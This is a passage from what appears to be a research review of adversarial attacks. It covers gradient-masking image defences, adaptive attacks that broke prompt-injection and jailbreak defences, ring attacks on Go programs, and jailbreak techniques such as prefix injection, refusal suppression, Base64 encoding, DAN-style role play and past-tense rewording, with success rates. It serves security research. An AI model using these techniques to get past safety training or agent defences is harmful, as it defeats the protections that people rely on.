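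The datasets and limits vary, so the table does not rank the defences. The 15% for cascade adversarial training is low, but close to what its designers had claimed, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce either adversarial training result below the claimed figure. The detector's designers told the researchers that they had not intended it as a defence. It failed even against attackers who did not try to evade it, because it missed adversarial images that the classifier labelled with high confidence.

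### A smooth stand-in for a step with no gradient

Many of the defences clean up the image before classifying it. If $g$ is the cleaning step and $f$ the classifier, the defended model is $f(g(x))$. When $g$ involves something like rounding, its gradient is zero or undefined almost everywhere. But a cleaning step is supposed to leave an ordinary image looking much the same, so $g(x)\approx x$, and the attacker can treat $g$ as if it did nothing when calculating the gradient:

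$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\approx \nabla_z f(z)\Big|_{z=g(x)}.$$

Athalye and colleagues called this backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The general version replaces any awkward step with a smooth function that behaves similarly.

In an invented example, an image has two pixels. The defence rounds them to the nearest tenth, giving $z_1$ and $z_2$, and the classifier labels the image "cat" when $4z_1-3z_2-0.8$ is above zero. The attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.04 and moves in steps of 0.02.

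| Stage | Pixels | Pixels after rounding | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 0.58 and 0.42 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.4 |
| After one step | 0.56 and 0.44 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.4 |
| After two steps | 0.54 and 0.46 | 0.5 and 0.5 | −0.3 |

An ordinary gradient attack fails because 0.58 still rounds to 0.6 after a tiny change, so the gradient is zero. If the attacker pretends that rounding does nothing, the gradient is 4 for the first pixel and −3 for the second, so the attacker lowers the first and raises the second. The first step doesn't change the score, but the second step pushes both pixels past a rounding boundary, and the classifier stops answering "cat".

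The attacker uses the stand-in only to choose a direction and keeps the real rounding when calculating the score. Athalye and colleagues found that using the stand-in for both steps was much less effective on one defence and useless on another.

Thermometer encoding was a real test of the technique. Its designers accepted Goodfellow and colleagues' argument that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, and tried to break the linearity. With ten levels, a pixel value of 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros, and a small change usually leaves the code unchanged. The designers built an attack for these codes and reported 50% accuracy against it, or 80% with adversarial training. Their results already contained one of the five warning signs, because adversarial images made on a different model had lowered the 80% to 67%.

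Athalye and colleagues attacked the defence using a smooth approximation of the encoding. Accuracy fell from 50% to zero for the encoding alone, and from 80% to 30% for the encoding combined with adversarial training. The combination did worse than adversarial training alone because the encoding had made the attack used in training too weak to teach the model much.

### Averaging over a defence's randomness

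Random defences need a different remedy. If a defence applies a random transformation $t$, a change that fools the classifier under one transformation may fail under the next. The attacker therefore looks for a change that works on average, using

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}[f(t(x))]=\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}[\nabla_x f(t(x))].$$

In practice, this means running the defence several times at each step and averaging the gradients. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced this technique, called expectation over transformation (EOT), to make adversarial images that still work when photographed from a different angle. A defence that resizes images at random poses the same mathematical problem as a change in camera angle.

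The designers of random resizing and padding tested it with an attack over a small fixed set of patterns, which left the classifier with 32.8% accuracy. They dismissed a larger version of the attack as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues drew new random patterns at each step and reduced accuracy to zero, even though they counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the classifier in all ten of ten trials. For stochastic activation pruning, averaging ten gradients per step was enough to break the defence.

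Breaking some defences required both techniques. One such defence removed random pixels and filled them in using a step that had no gradient. For vanishing and exploding gradients, Athalye and colleagues proposed searching only among images that the cleaning step would leave unchanged, so that the attacker never has to calculate a gradient through it. This worked less well on Defense-GAN, because its imperfect cleaning step altered images it should have left unchanged. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA instead and succeeded 45% of the time.

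Both main techniques soon spread beyond the defences that had prompted them. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the manual for a software library, describes averaging as a ready-made component that users can wrap around a classifier.

Gradient masking also continued to make models look more robust than they were. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes a model with no rounding or similar step that appeared to keep 90.8% accuracy under attack, but its true accuracy was below 20%. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found that two existing checks would have exposed the masking in that defence. Masking can also arise by accident. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), models trained to read ballots had zero gradients because of limits on numerical precision, and using a different loss function avoided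 the problem.

### Thirteen defences and no common recipe

Designers responded to the 2018 results by testing their own defences with adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimated that almost no papers did this in 2017, a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. They then chose thirteen defences from leading conferences to represent different ideas, and got past all of them. The designers of twelve confirmed that the attacks worked, and the thirteenth group didn't reply.

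Designers often copied adaptive attacks from earlier papers without changing them to suit the new defence. ME-Net, for example, removes random pixels from an image and rebuilds it. Its designers attacked it using a stand-in for the rebuilding step, but did not average over the random choices at each step of the attack. Tramèr and colleagues reproduced the reported 35% accuracy, then reduced it to 15% by averaging over 40 random choices per step. They also found that the rebuilt images were not close to the originals, although using the stand-in meant assuming that they were.

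Two similar detectors needed different attacks. The first, from a paper called *The Odds are Odd*, adds noise to an image and checks whether the classifier's scores shift in a suspicious way. Its designers had attacked it with PGD plus averaging, with little success. Tramèr and colleagues worked out that PGD was pushing the classifier to be more confident than it is on ordinary images, which gave the attack away. Averaging over the noise did not help with that. They instead searched for an altered image $x'$ whose scores $z(x')$ matched those of an ordinary image $x_t$ from another class, by minimising

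$$\|z(x')-z(x_t)\|_2^2.$$

This always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught 17% or 10% of the images, depending on its settings. When the attack also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none. The designers had claimed a detection rate of 71.4%.

The second detector, *Turning a Weakness into a Strength*, checks an image's stability under noise and counts how many steps an attack needs to change its label. The designers' own attack combined four goals in one loss function and used BPDA where the gradient was missing. Tramèr and colleagues thought that attack too complicated to work. They made an adversarial image that the classifier labelled with high confidence, then used binary search to move it back towards the original until it passed both checks. This reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to zero, and the detector caught none of the adversarial images.

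One defence, a set of networks trained to disagree with one another, had no masking to overcome. Its reported accuracy was 48% against attacks that stopped after ten steps. Tripling the step size reduced accuracy to 26%, and running 250 steps reduced it to 10%. Repeating the attack from new starting points and then adding a very different attack reduced it to zero.

k-Winners-Take-All breaks its gradients on purpose by keeping only the largest values in each layer. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points near the image and reduced accuracy from 50.0% to 0.16%. Averaging was designed for defences that make random choices, which this one does not, but it still helped because the gradient at any single point describes only a tiny region.

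Tramèr and colleagues drew six recurring themes from these attacks, such as identifying the part of a defence that matters and choosing a loss that rises only when the attack gets closer to success. No theme applied to all thirteen defences. In one case they went against their own advice and used a loss they considered badly chosen, which still cut accuracy to 1.5%. AutoAttack, then the best automated attack, had been tried on four of the same defences. It only partly succeeded on two of them, both of which Tramèr and colleagues broke completely.

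"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" concluded that people must design adaptive attacks by hand, since anyone can build a weak defence that happens to stop a particular attack. This was reasonable in 2020, before AI agents could read a defence's code and write attacks on it. The paper's warning against copying attacks has held up better. Rerunning BPDA and averaging unchanged often failed. The principle behind both methods was that an attack fails when the quantity it follows stops pointing towards an adversarial example, and this suggested a different remedy for each defence.

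Some broken defences still offered some protection. Tramèr and colleagues initially expected one defence, which used adversarial training to detect altered images, to survive. They reduced its robustness from 55% to 37% and doubted that they could reduce it much further.

### Twelve defences of language models

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argued that researchers had forgotten the lessons of the broken image defences when they turned to chatbots and agents. Most papers tested a defence on a fixed collection of old jailbreaks or prompt injections, or ran a general search method without adapting it to the defence. Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defences of four types: those that add instructions to the prompt, those that train the model on known attacks, those that use a separate detector, and those that rely on a check the attacker isn't supposed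 to know about.

Their attacks all follow the same loop. The attacker proposes inputs, scores the defended system's responses, and uses the most promising inputs to propose better ones. They ran this loop in four ways: with gradients, with reinforcement learning (which trains an attacking model by rewarding success), with a search in which a language model rewrites earlier attempts, and with human testers. For each defence, they chose the method that seemed most likely to work.

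In the original evaluations, attack success rates against most of the defences were near zero. The new attacks exceeded 90% against most of them. The success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, rose from 2% to 96%. An attack using reinforcement learning reached 100% against Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to resist jailbreaks. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) cites a separate attack that also reached 100% against Circuit Breakers, after three changes to the attack used in the defence's original evaluation.

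The table gives the attack success rates of one fixed prompt injection and of the search on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks for AI agents.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
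| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The next four defences are detectors. MELON runs the model a second time with a harmless dummy task and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions in both runs.

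The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so a defence tested only against that attack would have scored perfectly even if it did nothing. Some defences did help on that model against the search attack. Spotlighting, for example, reduced the attack's success rate from 75% to 47%. The search attack never reached 90% success on GPT-5 Mini, so the headline figure depends partly on the underlying model. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger search budget would close the gap. PIGuard was the most resistant defence on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the agent completed only 39% of ordinary tasks with it, down from 74%.

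The gap between the fixed attack and the search reflects both adaptation to the defence and the search's greater strength as an attack. On Gemini 2.5 Pro without a defence, the search raised success from 30% to 100%. The tests against MELON on the open model Llama 3.3 70B provide a cleaner comparison. The search succeeded 76% of the time without information about the defence. When the researchers gave it a full description, it found inputs that behaved differently in the real run and the dummy run, and success rose to 95%.

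### What human testers added

More than 500 people competed online for $20,000 in prizes. They wrote prompt injections, watched how the agent responded and tried again. They beat every challenge. Of 29 scenarios that the search had also attempted, at least one person succeeded on every one, while the search succeeded on 69%.

That comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them worked on each scenario, while the search had a single run of at most 800 queries. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. The results show that a crowd finds attacks that one automated run misses, but they are weak evidence that a typical tester is better than the search.

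Human testers matter more for language models than they did for image models, because people can write and revise persuasive text but can't work out by eye which thousand pixels of a photograph to adjust. Nasr and colleagues found gradient attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommended methods that work directly with text. They also had to check the automated attacks by hand. In one experiment, the attacking model learned to raise its score by repeating a string many times, which exploited a tendency of language models and gave no information about the defence.

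### How far the image lessons apply to language models

Nasr and colleagues describe jailbreaks and prompt injections as instances of the same problem that researchers had studied in images for a decade. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, stress the differences from that earlier work. They argue that the problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate, and that another decade of work may produce little meaningful progress. Carlini and Tramèr co-authored both papers, so the papers do not represent opposing groups of researchers.

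In the image studies, an attack succeeded if a change below a stated limit produced the wrong label. Jailbreaks have no such limit, since any text might work. "Harmful" also has no formal definition, so the measured success rate depends on the judge used to classify the answers. In a workshop version of *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando and colleagues describe a defence that blocks any answer its own internal judge considers unsafe. If the evaluators use the same judge, the defence automatically gets a perfect score. Companies also update their models without notice, so other researchers may be unable to repeat a result.

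A failed attack is also harder to interpret in text. Athalye and colleagues could inspect a gradient, find that it was zero and explain why. When a search over text fails, the defence may be good or the search may be poor, and no simple check shows which. The five warning signs depend on measurable limits and reliable gradient attacks, so they don't carry over to text unchanged.

These objections apply much more to jailbreaks than to prompt injections. Rando and colleagues acknowledge that a prompt injection often has a clear goal, such as making an agent send a forbidden email, and a researcher can check whether it succeeded. Of the twelve defences Nasr and colleagues tested, ten were against prompt injection, and only two depended on judging whether an answer was harmful. Unreliable judges are therefore unlikely to undermine their main finding. The finding is less informative about how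 much safer one defence is than another, and they say that their numbers are not necessarily comparable across defences.

Rando and colleagues consider whether the field looks worse only because it has moved from toy problems to real ones. They accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but see little improvement in the worst case. For research meant to advance understanding, they recommend narrow, formally defined problems, much as the limit on pixel changes gave image researchers something to measure.

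Some agent defences restrict which actions an agent may take, instead of trying to recognise malicious text. Nasr and colleagues left out defences that make the agent plan its actions before it reads untrusted material, because their attacks were bound to fail against these in most of the chosen scenarios, but they noted that such defences suit only some tasks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a protocol for testing defences that control actions, including CaMeL, which Nasr and colleagues left out. The attacker knows the defence's rules and optimises against them, and the evaluator also measures how much useful work the agent can still do. Attack success rates near zero under those conditions would be much better evidence of security than the near-zero rates first reported for most of the twelve defences.

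## A Go attack that people learned and reused

Go programs have been stronger than the best human players since the late 2010s. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent that loses to most amateurs but beats KataGo, the strongest open-source program at the time, in nearly every game. An expert player studied the opponent's games, worked out the idea behind its attack, and used it by hand against several programs. We can therefore use this case to compare reusing an attack unchanged with reusing the idea behind it.

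### A weakness for rings

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the whole group. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins, so losing one large group can decide the game.

KataGo has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates each side's chance of winning. KataGo also searches through possible continuations before each move. A visit is one step of that search, and more visits per move usually mean stronger play. Wang and colleagues estimated that KataGo plays like a weak professional without search, and that with more than about 128 visits per move it plays better than any human.

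The attack exploits groups that form a ring. The opponent first places a small group that looks doomed, and KataGo surrounds it, forming a ring of stones. The opponent then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could usually save the ring by capturing some of the stones around or inside it, but it plays elsewhere until the opponent captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and this estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. In one game that the researchers analysed in detail, they thought someone who had played for only a few months might have found the saving move.

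### Training an opponent against one program

KataGo learned Go by playing against itself. Wang and colleagues trained their adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo, using only the adversary's side of those games. They didn't use KataGo's weights or gradients, but they could run its network on any position. When the adversary searched ahead, it used its own network to choose its moves and KataGo's network to predict the replies.

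An untrained network almost always loses to a strong program, so it has difficulty learning how to win. The researchers therefore trained their network against an early, weak version of KataGo first and moved to a harder version whenever the network's win rate passed a threshold. Once they reached the strongest version, they gradually raised its search to 131,072 visits per move.

Their first training run produced an opponent that exploited a different weakness. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and KataGo passed while enemy stones still stood in its territory, so it lost under the computer scoring rules it was using. The opponent won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. Wang and colleagues then changed KataGo's code so that it could not pass too early, and the same opponent lost all 1,000 test games. But when they repeated the training against the patched program,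 the new opponent learned the ring attack, which also works on the unpatched program.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At 10 million visits, KataGo needs more than an hour per move on a good home computer, so search is not a practical defence. The opponent played more than 2,300 games on a public server and ranked at about the level of a novice. Beginners beat it, so it was not simply a stronger player than KataGo.

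### Tests of what goes wrong

Wang and colleagues tested whether the ring itself caused the mistake by making pairs of positions that differed by one or two stones, so that the ring was complete in one and had a gap in the other. The change barely affected who was winning or which groups could survive, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently.

The researchers then compared the network's activations (its internal values) on each pair. In layer 26 of about 40, two or three channels differed across the whole board. The same channels differed between the original KataGo and a version trained on ring positions. As a control, the researchers moved a stone in a position whose ring already had a gap, and those channels showed no unusual change. This is good evidence that the channels respond to rings, but weaker evidence that they cause the blunder, because the researchers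 did not alter the channels to see whether KataGo then judged the position correctly.

David Wu, KataGo's creator, suggested that the cause may be counting the same liberties more than once. To judge whether a group is safe, the network has to combine information about liberties from all along the group. On a ring, that information may travel past its starting point and be counted again. The network could then evaluate a ring with four liberties as if it had eight or twelve. The activation results fit this explanation but do not test the double counting directly.

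Wang and colleagues also tested how much search KataGo needed to correct the mistake. Their Go expert picked ten lost games and found the last position in each from which KataGo could still have won. With 1,600 visits, KataGo chose a losing move in all ten. With 500,000, it chose a winning move in eight. But these games were against an earlier version of the opponent. A later version, trained against more search, set its traps further ahead, and the average number of moves between KataGo's last chance to win and the capture rose from 6.4 to 8.4. In five positions from games KataGo had lost with 1 million visits, it did not find a winning move even with a billion.

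### The trained opponent and the human expert

Wang and colleagues first tried input transfer, playing the trained opponent unchanged against two other superhuman programs. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). The best human players almost never beat these programs, so even a few wins by a novice-level opponent are evidence of a shared weakness. The opponent was also at a disadvantage because its search still predicted KataGo's replies, which often differed from the moves the other programs played.

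Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, studied the opponent's games and then played without computer help. His plan had three steps: get the program to surround a small group, surround the resulting ring, and make the capture certain before the program defends. He also had to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, the strongest program then available on the public server KGS. He also won after giving it nine free stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move. Other people have since used ring attacks against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt.

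The 6% and 93% win rates come from different targets, so the gap between them doesn't directly measure how much more useful the principle was than the finished attack. JBXKata005 is a customised KataGo, so the 14 wins against it are weak evidence of transfer to unrelated programs. The wins against Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and the others are better evidence, though Wang and colleagues give no human win rates against those programs. Pelrine is also a far better player than the trained opponent, and some of his success must have come from ordinary skill, but skill alone can't explain it because top professionals normally lose to these programs.

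The idea should carry over to other Go programs better than the trained opponent does. The opponent had learned a routine that suited KataGo's particular replies and could not revise it during a game. A person who knows that the aim is to capture a ring can choose another way to build one when the program makes an unexpected move. The opponent's routine was specific even to particular versions of KataGo. After the researchers trained the opponent further to beat a newer version, its win rate against the old one at 4,096 visits fell from 97.3% to 55.8%.

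The principle Pelrine used described the program's behaviour, so he didn't need to know why the network misjudges rings. It would have worked equally well if Wu's theory of double counting had been wrong.

### Three attempts at a defence

Wu began training KataGo on ring positions in December 2022. At first, about 0.08% of its practice games started from these positions, which he had chosen by hand. He included similar groups with different numbers of liberties so that the network had to learn the difference. By May 2023, the original opponent won none of 400 games against KataGo with search. Wang and colleagues then trained the opponent further against the new version, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

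In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. The first was Wu's, which trained later versions of KataGo on ring positions for longer. For the second, they ran nine rounds of training KataGo against the latest attack and then training a new attack against the updated KataGo. For the third, they used a different type of neural network.

They attacked each defended program by rerunning Wang and colleagues' training method, usually starting from an existing opponent. The table's last column gives the computation used to train the attacker as a share of the computation used to train the program it attacked. By the same accounting, the original attack used 10%, though Wang and colleagues had estimated 14%.

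| Defended program | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Ring with a small group inside | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
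| After nine rounds | Ring with many exposed stones | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| New network type | Ring in a crowded position | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

Only the gift attack was really new. KataGo gives away two stones as if it could then capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. The attacker arranges the board so that the ban saves a group it would otherwise lose. In February 2024 Wu added positions from this attack and from the latest ring attack to KataGo's training. By May the gift attack's win rate had fallen from 91% to 0% and that ring attack's from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained the attack with the larger ring, and it won most of its games.

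The ring attacks differ in the size and position of the ring and in the shape of the group inside it. These differences hardly matter to a person, because a player who understands one ring attack can almost certainly stop the others, usually by capturing the group inside. The programs learned to stop the rings they had trained on but not to reliably stop new ones. During the nine rounds, each new version of KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against the previous attacker when KataGo used 256 visits. The next attacker usually found another ring that worked, at least when KataGo searched little.

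The defences did make attacks harder. The attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits after the nine rounds won only 4% at 4,096 visits, while the original attack had won 97.3% against the undefended program with the same number of visits. Finding new attacks also took a lot of computation. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much as training the defenders. Tseng and colleagues think that training against many more attacks might eventually work, if someone finds a way to produce them with less computation.

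The gift attack is a real case where failed input transfer did not mean the target was safe. The gift attacker won no games against two other programs, one of them the 2022 version of KataGo, even when they searched very little. But when Wu examined older KataGo networks, he found that they misjudged the positions the gift attack creates. The weakness was probably there already, and the attacker probably had not learned to reach those positions against a different program.

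Pelrine tried several of the new attacks by hand. He beat the December 2023 KataGo with the larger ring on his third attempt, at 4,096 visits. Another version of the ring attack took him more than 20 attempts at 512 visits. His gift attack worked when KataGo used a single visit, but failed repeatedly at 256 and 512. That attack needs KataGo to search enough to rate the gift highly but not enough to detect the danger. The principle is easy to understand, but a person can't easily arrange the whole board to keep that balance without a computer.

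### The network type and self-play

The third defence tested a possible explanation for why so many programs have the same weakness. KataGo and the other open-source programs used convolutional networks, which process the board by repeatedly combining information from nearby points. Wu had proposed that these networks learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that the rule fails on large groups. A vision transformer can compare distant points directly, so it might avoid the problem.

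Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program that used a vision transformer, without including ring positions in its training. The program won two of three games against professionals. The original opponent, unchanged, still won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits, and further training produced the attacker that won 78% at 65,536 visits. Training that attacker took more than four times as much compute as training the program it beat, mainly because the attacker started from the original opponent and the transformer had a fairly short training run. The result is therefore poor evidence that attacking transformers takes little compute.

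A simpler test gives clearer evidence that the transformer misjudges rings. The researchers built a position on an 11-by-11 board in which Black was winning. At 512 visits, the program gave White a 79.9% chance of winning. When they changed one stone to break the ring, its estimate fell to 1.7%. Convolution can't be the whole explanation for the error, although a deeper transformer might do better.

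Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because a program that practises only against copies of itself may rarely meet an opponent that tries to build rings, and so may never learn to judge them. They did not test this by attacking a strong Go program trained in another way. Every program in these studies whose training is public learned mainly by self-play, so the ring attack's success across programs may be weak evidence about systems trained differently. Attacks are also unusually easy to study in Go. Every game has a clear winner, so researchers don't need the kind of judge used for jailbreaks, and an expert can see the ring on the board.

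In July 2026, the KataGo project released its first official version to support transformers, describing the new models as stronger and more efficient than all its earlier ones. It added the first transformers to its public training run in August. The failure of Tseng and colleagues' transformer is a good reason to test the new models on rings, but it doesn't show that they will fail too, because KataGo's training run had included ring positions since 2022.

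## Two causes proposed for jailbreaks, and the attacks built from them

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, people began sharing jailbreaks online, many of them prompts that told the chatbot to play a character with no rules. Pelrine could beat Go programs without knowing why they made the mistake he exploited, but Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, looked for the cause of chatbots' mistakes in how companies train them. They proposed two reasons why jailbreaks work and used them to design new attacks.

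### Competing objectives

A chatbot is first pretrained to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, then trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The first proposed cause of jailbreaks is competing objectives, which means that the model's capabilities (predicting text and following instructions) conflict with its safety goals. An attacker exploits this conflict with a prompt that forces the model to choose between giving a forbidden answer and giving a response that its non-safety training heavily penalises.

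Wei and colleagues traced the conflict to the quantity that training maximises. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of GPT-4, it was roughly

$$\text{reward} - \beta\,(\text{drift from the earlier model}) + \gamma\,(\text{skill at predicting ordinary text}),$$

where the reward estimates how much people would like an answer, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the weight of the other two terms. Only the reward can teach the model to refuse, and it also teaches the model to be helpful. The other terms keep the model close to what it learned before. A chatbot doesn't calculate this sum when it answers a user, so the competition is really between habits that training left behind.

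In prefix injection, one attack built on this idea, the attacker tells the model to begin its answer with an agreeable phrase. The instruction looks harmless, so the model follows it. In ordinary text, a refusal rarely comes right after cheerful agreement, so the model then tends to answer. In refusal suppression, the attacker forbids the usual wording of a refusal, such as apologies and disclaimers. Style injection does the same less directly, for example by banning long words, which makes it hard for the model to produce its usual polished refusal.

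The same account applies to jailbreaks already in circulation. DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a widely shared role-play prompt, gave the model dense instructions for playing a character and a fixed label to put at the start of its answers.

### Mismatched generalization

Pretraining covers many more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can learn to understand requests in forms it has never learned to refuse. This failure of safety training to extend to an area where the model has capabilities is called mismatched generalization.

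The main example is Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols. GPT-4 and Claude could read it, presumably because it appeared in their pretraining data. Wei and colleagues thought the safety training probably did not include Base64 requests, but they had to infer this because the companies had not published their training data.

The same reasoning suggested disguising requests with simple ciphers, missing vowels, synonyms for sensitive words, and words split into pieces. It also suggested attacks that leave the request undisguised but place it among unrelated ones or ask for an unusual output format. Wei and colleagues also had the models invent disguises. Claude came up with Base64 without help, and GPT-4 combined Spanish with leetspeak, which replaces letters with similar-looking symbols.

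### The experiments of 2023

Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo in April and May 2023. Their 32 harmful requests came from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing, so the companies had already had a chance to train against them. They tried 30 prompting methods, including the unaltered request, several controls and four popular jailbreaks from a public website. Each model gave one response per prompt, with randomness turned off.

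The researchers labelled every response by hand. They counted a response as a success only if it was harmful and on topic, and labelled responses that were neither refusals nor successes "unclear". The table gives success rates for some of the methods. All three models are long out of date, so the figures are useful for testing the explanation but of little use for judging today's chatbots.

| Method | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
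|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered request | 3% | 0% | 3% |
| Prefix injection | 22% | 0% | 28% |
| Control: the prefix is a plain greeting | 6% | 0% | 3% |
| Refusal suppression | 25% | 16% | 28% |
| Control: the rules reversed | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Base64 request and answer | 34% | 38% | 3% |
| Base64 request only | 9% | 0% | 0% |
| Base64 answer only | 6% | 3% | 0% |
| Three techniques combined | 56% | 66% | 0% |
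| Four techniques combined | 69% | 84% | 3% |
| Five techniques combined | 94% | 81% | 3% |
| AIM, a public role-play jailbreak | 75% | 0% | 97% |
| At least one of 28 methods | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The three-technique attack combined prefix injection, refusal suppression and Base64. The next combination added style injection, and the one after that also added a request for website content. The last row shows the results of choosing the best method for each request after all the methods had been tried.

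Wei and colleagues then tried three of the best attacks on 317 new requests. GPT-4 wrote the requests, and they kept only those that both GPT-4 and Claude refused when asked directly. They did not look at the requests until they had collected the data. The five-technique attack worked on 93% of the requests with GPT-4 and 87% with Claude.

The results on Claude are the best evidence that the explanation was useful. Three of the four public jailbreaks never worked on it, and the fourth worked on 9% of requests. Claude also failed to answer a harmless question under two of these jailbreaks, which suggests that Anthropic had trained it to refuse that style of role play altogether. The combined attacks still reached a success rate of 84%. This is principle transfer, because methods designed from the explanation worked where the old ones failed. But Wei and colleagues held back only requests,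 not models, for the final test.

The success rates also don't measure the quality of the answers. Wei and colleagues thought the answers often looked informative, but did not score them. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) scored answers with StrongREJECT and found that many attacks using ciphers or rare languages produced much poorer answers than their refusal rates suggested.

### Whether the two causes could be wrong

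Almost any jailbreak either gives the model some reason to comply or puts the request in some unusual form, so a researcher who has seen it work can nearly always assign it to one of the two causes. Explaining a jailbreak by mismatched generalization can also be circular. If the only evidence that safety training missed a kind of prompt is that the prompt succeeded, the explanation just repeats the result. Researchers still sort attacks by the two causes, as in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026), but their ability to do so is poor evidence that the causes are real.

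The controls are better evidence because they could have had the opposite result. Reversing the rules in refusal suppression cut the attack's success on GPT-4 from 8 of 32 requests to none. If any odd instruction were enough to distract the model, the reversed version should still have worked. The control for prefix injection is less decisive, since success fell from 7 requests to 2, and prefix injection never worked on Claude.

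If mismatched generalization is a cause of jailbreaks, an encoding should work as an attack only on models that can read it. GPT-3.5 Turbo could not answer a harmless question written in Base64, and the Base64 attack worked no better than the unaltered request. The combined attacks, which included Base64, also failed, though AIM worked on 97% of requests. Larger models were therefore vulnerable to attacks that a smaller model could not understand.

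Part of that prediction was bound to be right, since no model can comply with a request it can't read. The other part, that a model which can read Base64 will refuse less often when a request is encoded that way, could have been wrong, and the evidence for it is weaker. When only the request was in Base64, GPT-4 complied with 3 of 32 requests (5 when the prompt contained only the encoded request), compared with 1 in plain English. In one published example, it decoded the request, wrote it out and refused. The attack was much more effective when the model also had to answer in Base64.

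Wei and colleagues took this to mean that the words a model has already written influence whether it refuses, as they do in prefix injection. Alternatively, safety training may never have taught models to write refusals in Base64, which would be mismatched generalization again. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, so even the clearest example of one cause may involve both.

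GPT-4 could not reliably follow instructions in ROT13, a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places, and 62% of its responses to the ROT13 attack were unclear. Wei and colleagues suggested that GPT-5 might be able to follow ROT13 instructions, and that larger models would generally have more abilities of this kind for attackers to exploit. They concluded that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. For example, a simple filter that can't decode Base64 can't block a harmful request written in it.

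Wei and colleagues could not look inside the commercial models, so they could test competing objectives only through prompts. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which researchers strengthened or weakened particular attention heads, the components that let a model draw on earlier text. They had linked some heads to continuing a text and others to safety, and changing them could move a model from refusing to continuing. This supports the idea of two opposed tendencies, though it doesn't show which stage of training produced them.

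### Requests in the past tense

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, found a much simpler attack, which turns requests for instructions into questions about how people used to do the same thing. GPT-3.5 Turbo reworded each of 100 harmful requests up to 20 times, and the attack on a request counted as successful if any version got a harmful answer. They repeated the experiment with the future tense to see whether the past tense itself mattered.

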